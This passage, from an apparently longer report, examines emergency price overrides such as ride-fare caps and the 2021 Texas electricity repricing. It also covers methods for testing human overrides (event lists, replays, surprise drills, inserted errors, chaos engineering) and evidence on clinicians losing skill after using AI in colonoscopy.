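| Refunds and free rides | Uber after the attacks in Sydney and London | The company, if drivers keep their pay | People who saw the fare and didn't travel |
| Restitution | Blueground after the Los Angeles wildfires | The company that charged too much | People who rented elsewhere or left |
| Cancelled trades | Nickel in London, March 2022 | Traders who had sold at the high price | Anyone who had made other deals relying on the trade |
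| No repair | Texas, 2021 | Buyers of power and, later, their customers | Everyone who overpaid |

A refund is the quickest repair because the company knows who paid and how much. But if drivers keep their share, refunding the surge costs the company more than it earned from it. If surge pricing raised a $20 fare to $100 and the company kept 20%, it earned $16 of the extra $80 and the driver received $64. Refunding the full $80 would leave the company with a $64 loss on the surge. During the 2023 Sydney rail failure, Uber promised to automatically refund anything above its cap, so riders did not have to apply.

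Restitution through a court is slower. According to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Recovers Full Restitution for Fire Survivors* (2026), the furnished-rental company Blueground settled the city's price-gouging case in May 2026, sixteen months after the fires. It must repay tenants whatever they paid above the legal limit and pay $1.2 million in penalties to the city and county. If a company only had to return the excess, it would lose nothing by overcharging and waiting to see whether anyone sued. The city's suit against Airbnb also seeks restitution.

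The Texas legislature helped companies borrow against their losses, which spreads the cost over time but doesn't remove it. KUT reported that households would pay much of it through their bills for years. Mondaq's *More Polar Vortex 2021 Fallout and Texas Two Step* reports a small repair, in which regulators ordered the return of improper payments for reserve services but left energy prices unchanged.

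### Why repricing gets harder with time

Correcting a wrong price later does not undo the many decisions already based on it. During the storm, factories stopped work because power cost $9,000, and lowering the price afterwards does not restore their lost production. Nor does it change other contracts that have already settled at the market price.

Suppose a retailer needs 100 megawatt-hours and has a contract in which a generator pays it the difference whenever the market price is above $50 per megawatt-hour. If the price reaches $9,000, the retailer pays the market $900,000 and receives $895,000 from the generator, so its power costs $5,000. The generator sells the same amount to the market for $900,000 and keeps $5,000 after paying the retailer, so the contract protects both of them.

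If ERCOT corrects the price to $50 before the contract settles, the retailer still ends up paying $5,000 and the generator still ends up receiving $5,000. If the correction comes afterwards, the market returns $895,000 to the retailer, which has also kept the generator's payment and so gains a new windfall. The generator has to return $895,000 to the market after already paying that amount to the retailer, which leaves it $890,000 down.

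In Texas, the settlement of futures contracts set a deadline for correcting energy prices. The monitor's letter about those prices was dated 4 March, and D'Andrea told the meeting on the 5th that futures contracts for the disputed hours would settle at four o'clock that afternoon. By 11 March, the monitor conceded that many had settled and that a full correction would now have more unintended effects. It suggested that the commission at least cap the price of reserves and stop paying generators for energy they had never produced. Buyers could not have insured against those charges, and generators could have kept the $9,000 for the energy they did supply.

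Repricing also needs a replacement price, and nobody can observe what the market would have charged without the override. Moore (2021) reports that Vistra, Luminant's parent company, commissioned a study to estimate that price. When one side pays for an estimate, the other is likely to produce its own. An organisation can avoid much of this dispute by announcing at the start that emergency prices are provisional and naming the price that will replace them. The commission's first order came close to doing so for the hours already past, but the commission then changed its mind.

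### What an override leaves in the data

Emergency prices stay in the records after the emergency, and later rules may use them. Uber's cap formula leaves emergency days out of its reference period for this reason. Under Spain's formula, a $20 trip could cost at most $39 if the multiplier had averaged 1.3 over the previous 30 days. If five of those days had instead fallen in an earlier emergency, with an uncapped multiplier of 5.0, the average would rise to 1.92 and the limit to $57.50. People in the second emergency could then be charged more because of the first.

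An override can also change the rules that apply after it ends. In 2021, a few days of prices set mostly by order were enough to lower ERCOT's price cap for the other ten months of the year. ERCOT adds up what a hypothetical gas plant would have earned during the year, and once the total passes $315,000 per megawatt, a lower cap applies for the rest of the year. By 4 March 2021 the total was $707,587, compared with about $50,000 for all of 2020. The disputed 33 hours contributed at most $297,000, so the storm would have triggered the lower cap even without them.

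Override periods cause a subtler problem when a model is fitted to data that includes them. ERCOT now prices reserves with a curve fitted to data from June 2014 to August 2025. That period includes the storm, and there is no stated exclusion for it in ERCOT's rules. The curve is based on spare capacity rather than prices, so the $9,000 order does not affect it directly. But the data includes the reserves recorded during the storm, some of which existed only because homes had no power. Four days out of more than 4,000 probably make little difference, though they could matter more in a model fitted only to emergencies.

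The distortion is greater if the override changes the outcome that the model is trying to predict. Suppose police raise the risk level by hand for 100 women whom the software rated as low-risk, and give them protection, which reduces the number who suffer further violence from 20 to 5. If engineers retrain the model without recording the protection, it will estimate a 5% risk for women in this situation instead of 20%. The new scores will be even lower, and officers who trust them will protect fewer of the women who need it.

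It is better to mark the records from override periods than to delete them. Deleting them would prevent this problem, but it would also remove most of the data on emergencies, which the model already lacks. For each result, the organisation needs to store the model's output, the result people received, and when the override began and ended. Engineers can then leave the marked records out of one model and use them in another that takes the override into account.

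Even a complete record may not establish what would have happened without the override. If the system stored a multiplier of 5.0 on a night when fares were capped at 2.0 times the normal rate, riders would not have faced the 5.0 multiplier without the cap, because the low fare itself brought in more requests and perhaps fewer drivers.

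## Testing an override before and after it is needed

A company's override log shows when each override began and ended, but it has no entry for an emergency that nobody noticed. An assessor who works only from that log will conclude that staff responded to every event. The assessment therefore has to start with a list of events that someone outside the company draws up.

### What an assessor should ask for

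The assessor should decide what counts as an event before looking at any prices. For a ride company, the rule might cover every time a rail line stopped for more than half an hour or police told the public to avoid an area. The assessor can then list the events from police alerts and transport agencies' incident records. Complaints about fares are a poor source because they leave out the nights when the cap worked.

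The rule also has to define when an event starts. Uber's delay after the London Bridge attack was 42 minutes from the first emergency call but 22 minutes from the first police tweet. A report should give both figures, because the longer one measures the delay riders experienced and the shorter one measures how quickly staff acted on public information.

The assessor can then ask the company for five figures:

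| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of events caught | Events that triggered the override, divided by all events on the list |
| Detection delay | Minutes from the start of the event to the start of the override, for each event |
| False triggers | Overrides that match no event on the list, and how many hours they lasted |
| Harm before the trigger | Trips at uncapped prices, and how much riders paid above the cap |
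| Time to end | Minutes from the end of the event to the end of the override |

A ride company should also report the share of requests that ended in a trip, because a price cap that is imposed quickly may still leave people without cars. Harm is harder to count in a court, because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

### A worked scorecard

Suppose a city has ten events a year, each with 1,500 trips spread evenly over three hours. Seven trigger the override after 40 minutes, and three never trigger it.

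| | Events | Uncapped trips in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override after 40 minutes | 7 | 333 | 2,333 |
| No override | 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| All events | 10 | | 6,833 of 15,000 (46%) |

Nearly half of the trips during the emergencies were uncapped, and two thirds of those were in the three missed events. If the company reports only its average delay of 40 minutes, that suggests riders paid uncapped fares for less than a quarter of each emergency.

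An improvement in the override can also increase the average delay. If staff catch one of the missed events after two hours, 500 more trips get the capped fare, but the average delay rises from 40 to 50 minutes. A manager whose bonus depends on that average has a financial incentive to let the event pass. Halving the delay in all seven events would give 1,167 more trips the capped fare, the same number as catching one of the missed events after 40 minutes. The company can choose the cheaper option only if it knows about the missed events.

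The assumption that trips are evenly spread probably favors the company, because many people leave at once. If half of each event's trips fall in the first 40 minutes, the uncapped total rises to 9,750, or 65%. The assessor also needs the amount riders overpaid, because a count of trips doesn't distinguish a multiplier of 1.1 from a multiplier of 5.

Ten events a year are too few to judge a company's performance in a single year. A company that catches 70% of events in the long run will catch between five and nine out of ten in most years, so a rise from seven to eight is weak evidence of improvement. Pooling events from several years or cities gives a more reliable estimate.

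The overall share can also hide where the override fails. For example, the company may have caught all six of the storms and rail breakdowns it had planned for, but only one of the four events it had not planned for. An assessor who wants to know whether the override works in unfamiliar situations has to report the two groups separately.

### Replaying past emergencies

In a replay, the assessor feeds stored requests, prices and public alerts to the software or the watch desk in the order they originally arrived. Neither gets information that was not available at the time. A replay is cheap, puts no rider at risk and can cover an ordinary year, so the assessor can count the false triggers in that year.

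Engineers can easily make replay results look too good by adjusting the trigger until it catches every emergency on file. A fairer test leaves one kind of event out of the adjustment. For example, they could set the trigger using floods and strikes, then replay an attack. This is still easier than handling a new kind of emergency, since somebody chose which data to store, but it is closer to that than replaying the events used to set the trigger.

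A replay cannot show what riders and drivers would have done under the cap, because the stored requests came from people who saw the uncapped fare. It also tests staff poorly if they know an emergency is coming. The assessor can reduce this problem by mixing emergencies with ordinary evenings or by running a drill without telling the staff.

### Drills that nobody expects

Flight simulators provide good evidence that warning people about a test changes the result. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, 20 airline pilots who averaged about 7,000 flying hours practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings lose lift. They then faced the same stall twice. In one run, they knew it would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, the researchers had told them they would be judging illusions of movement, and the stall began while they were looking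 away from the instruments to rate how sick they felt.

The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had practised it in the same session. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* describes an earlier experiment by Casner and colleagues with 18 pilots and three emergencies. Those pilots also responded more slowly and made more mistakes when an event surprised them. A drill that staff know about in advance will therefore probably overstate how well they would do in a real emergency.

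Unpredictable practice may also prepare people better. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested this by giving some pilots varied simulator exercises in an unpredictable order. According to PsyPost (2018), these pilots later used throttle and airspeed more effectively when surprised than pilots with more predictable training. A watch desk could practise a flood one month and a strike or a software fault the next. But a stall has a known procedure, so surprising a pilot with one tests whether the pilot recognises it and remembers the procedure. It does not show how people cope when nobody has written a procedure.

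Who runs a drill can affect the result as much as when it is run. US airports test their security screeners with role players who try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) normally ran these tests. In fiscal year 2015, the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. The contractor's results differed from the local staff's at most of the airports, and officials said the screeners had done worse in the contractor's tests.

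The officials suspected that local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport had trouble finding role players the screeners would not recognise. The TSA then kept the contractor on for another six months and discussed its findings with the airports more often, and the gap between the two sets of results narrowed. So an organisation can use an outside tester to correct its own drills as well as to replace them.

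For a ride company, a useful drill might begin with a call from the transport control room at three in the morning. An assessor times how long staff take to cap fares in a test district that riders can't see. A second drill, at rush hour, could add thousands of dummy requests to the staff's queue, since a team that copes with one call may fail when requests come from every car. The company needs a way to call off a drill within seconds if a real emergency begins, and it should not hold drills so often that staff assume every alarm is a drill.

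### Inserting known errors

An organisation can also place known errors in an operator's normal work and count how many the operator catches. Anthropic did this when it swapped a dangerous command into testers' sessions. Airports do it every day with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that people miss more threats when threats are rare, and that the added pictures make threats more frequent and give screeners feedback that real bags almost never provide.

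Experiments by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, support that reasoning. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and the T appeared in only 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays. Their false alarm rate was still at most about 2%.

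The researchers then had people look for two rare targets, a T and an O, and varied how often each appeared in the added displays. The benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter had appeared. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked more at items that resembled the frequent target, not because they inspected more of the display. A last experiment indicated that people improved because the target seemed more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

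That result suggests that inserting errors may not prepare staff for unexpected ones. If a ride company keeps inserting fares of ten times the usual level, its staff may get better at spotting absurd fares without getting better at spotting a normal-looking surge beside a bombed building. Students searching for letters are doing a very different task from staff checking fares, but the result gives little reason to think that a high catch rate on one kind of error carries over to another.

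When a test inserts errors, the software also has to withdraw them before anyone acts on them, or the test has to use invented cases. The fictional bomb shown to an airport screener disappears after the screener has answered, but a false risk score in a court file could send someone to jail if the judge believes it.

### Switching to the fallback on an ordinary day

Software firms deliberately break parts of their own services to see whether the fallbacks work. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix does it. For instance, if the service that picks films for each viewer fails, the fallback is a row of generally popular titles. The engineers had less confidence in such fallbacks because the software rarely used them.

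In one example, Netflix engineers take the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching, make it fail for a random 1% of users, and compare them with another 1% for whom it still works. If fewer people in the first group manage to start a video, the service matters more than its owners thought. All experiments together can affect at most 5% of the traffic in a region, and the software stops an experiment that harms too many users. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) describes a larger Netflix exercise called Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of an entire cloud region.

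The automated tests found "several cases" of badly chosen time limits and of services that were more essential than their owners had intended. Basiri and colleagues give no exact count and do not compare outages with and without the tests, so their results do not show how many failures the method prevents. A service can also pass a test and still have a fault. One Netflix service passed a test in which it returned errors, but the test did not cover a real incident in which its servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them.

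Netflix runs these experiments only on weekdays between nine and five, so that engineers are at work if something goes wrong. This schedule is sensible for testing software, but it leaves the night shift untested. Netflix also found that few teams used the tool voluntarily, and its central team began to generate and run experiments itself. If an organisation only permits override tests, hardly anyone may run them.

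A ride company could cap fares for an hour on an ordinary weekday in a few randomly chosen districts and compare them with similar districts. It would learn whether the cap reaches every phone, whether drivers get the right pay and how many requests go unanswered. Some riders would wait longer, so the test should be small. The test also wouldn't show whether staff would decide to use the cap when it was needed, because that decision has already been made for the test.

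### Whether operators lose the skill to take over

Regular days on the fallback might also keep operators in practice. The most direct recent evidence on Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist, the doctor who performs the procedure, examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

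The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, no better than the same doctors' rate before they had it.

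The comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors. However, the study did not count screening examinations, so the total workload may have risen much less. A change in the mix of patients seems a more serious problem. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

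Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, so part of the drop could be unusually high rates returning to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so it is unclear how much the drop harmed patients.

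Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Missing an adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case, but the remedy differs, because practice restores a lost skill, whereas doctors who have come to rely on the software need to look more carefully when it is off.

Later work has not confirmed the drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

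| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last period. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish study's main estimate, though the two studies counted different things.

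Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once the software is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to an override, because an operator who takes over for a night has relied on the system until that evening. But a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), fits this explanation badly. It covers a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Among the 4,712 patients analysed, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, though three years of ordinary learning could have masked a loss.

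*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only the Polish study. The risk is therefore plausible but unproven. An organisation can measure it in its own staff by recording how well they perform before the system is introduced, then comparing that with their performance on randomly chosen days when the system is off. All three studies concern growths that endoscopists look for every day, so they don't show how the same doctors would handle a case unlike any they had seen.

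### What regulators require and companies withhold

Test records can be missing even where they are required, as they were at some US airports. The TSA required every airport to upload its results from projected threat images each month, but GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported none in fiscal year 2013. Some older machines could not upload automatically, and staff had not done it by hand. On some new machines, software problems had forced airports to switch the images off for long periods. The TSA had no regular check on whether all airports had reported. It told GAO that it had issued new procedures for collecting the data in October 2016.

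The public cannot see the scores. GAO left them out of its 2016 report because they were sensitive, classified or unreliable, and its later audit, *Aviation Security*, also omitted covert test results. Secrecy makes sense because a smuggler could use the scores to choose an airport. But GAO's auditors could read the classified results, so someone outside the agency could check them.

Robotaxi companies face less scrutiny of this kind. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes Philip Koopman as saying after the San Francisco blackout that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. California's motor vehicle department said it was writing rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety and responsiveness. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff were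 on duty that night, so outsiders cannot tell how large an emergency the team could have handled.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 will require the organisations that use them to keep those logs for at least six months. Neither article requires anyone to publish how often staff overrode the system or how long they took. These rules do not cover surge pricing. Uber does not publish a list of the emergencies in which it capped fares, and it refused to disclose the level of its cap during the 2025 rail dispute in Sydney.

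Electricity markets disclose far more than ride companies do. Australia's market operator published when each state crossed the price threshold in June 2022, along with the orders it gave to generators. A ride company could publish the start, end and level of each cap after the emergency, and an assessor could compare these with the police's list of events.
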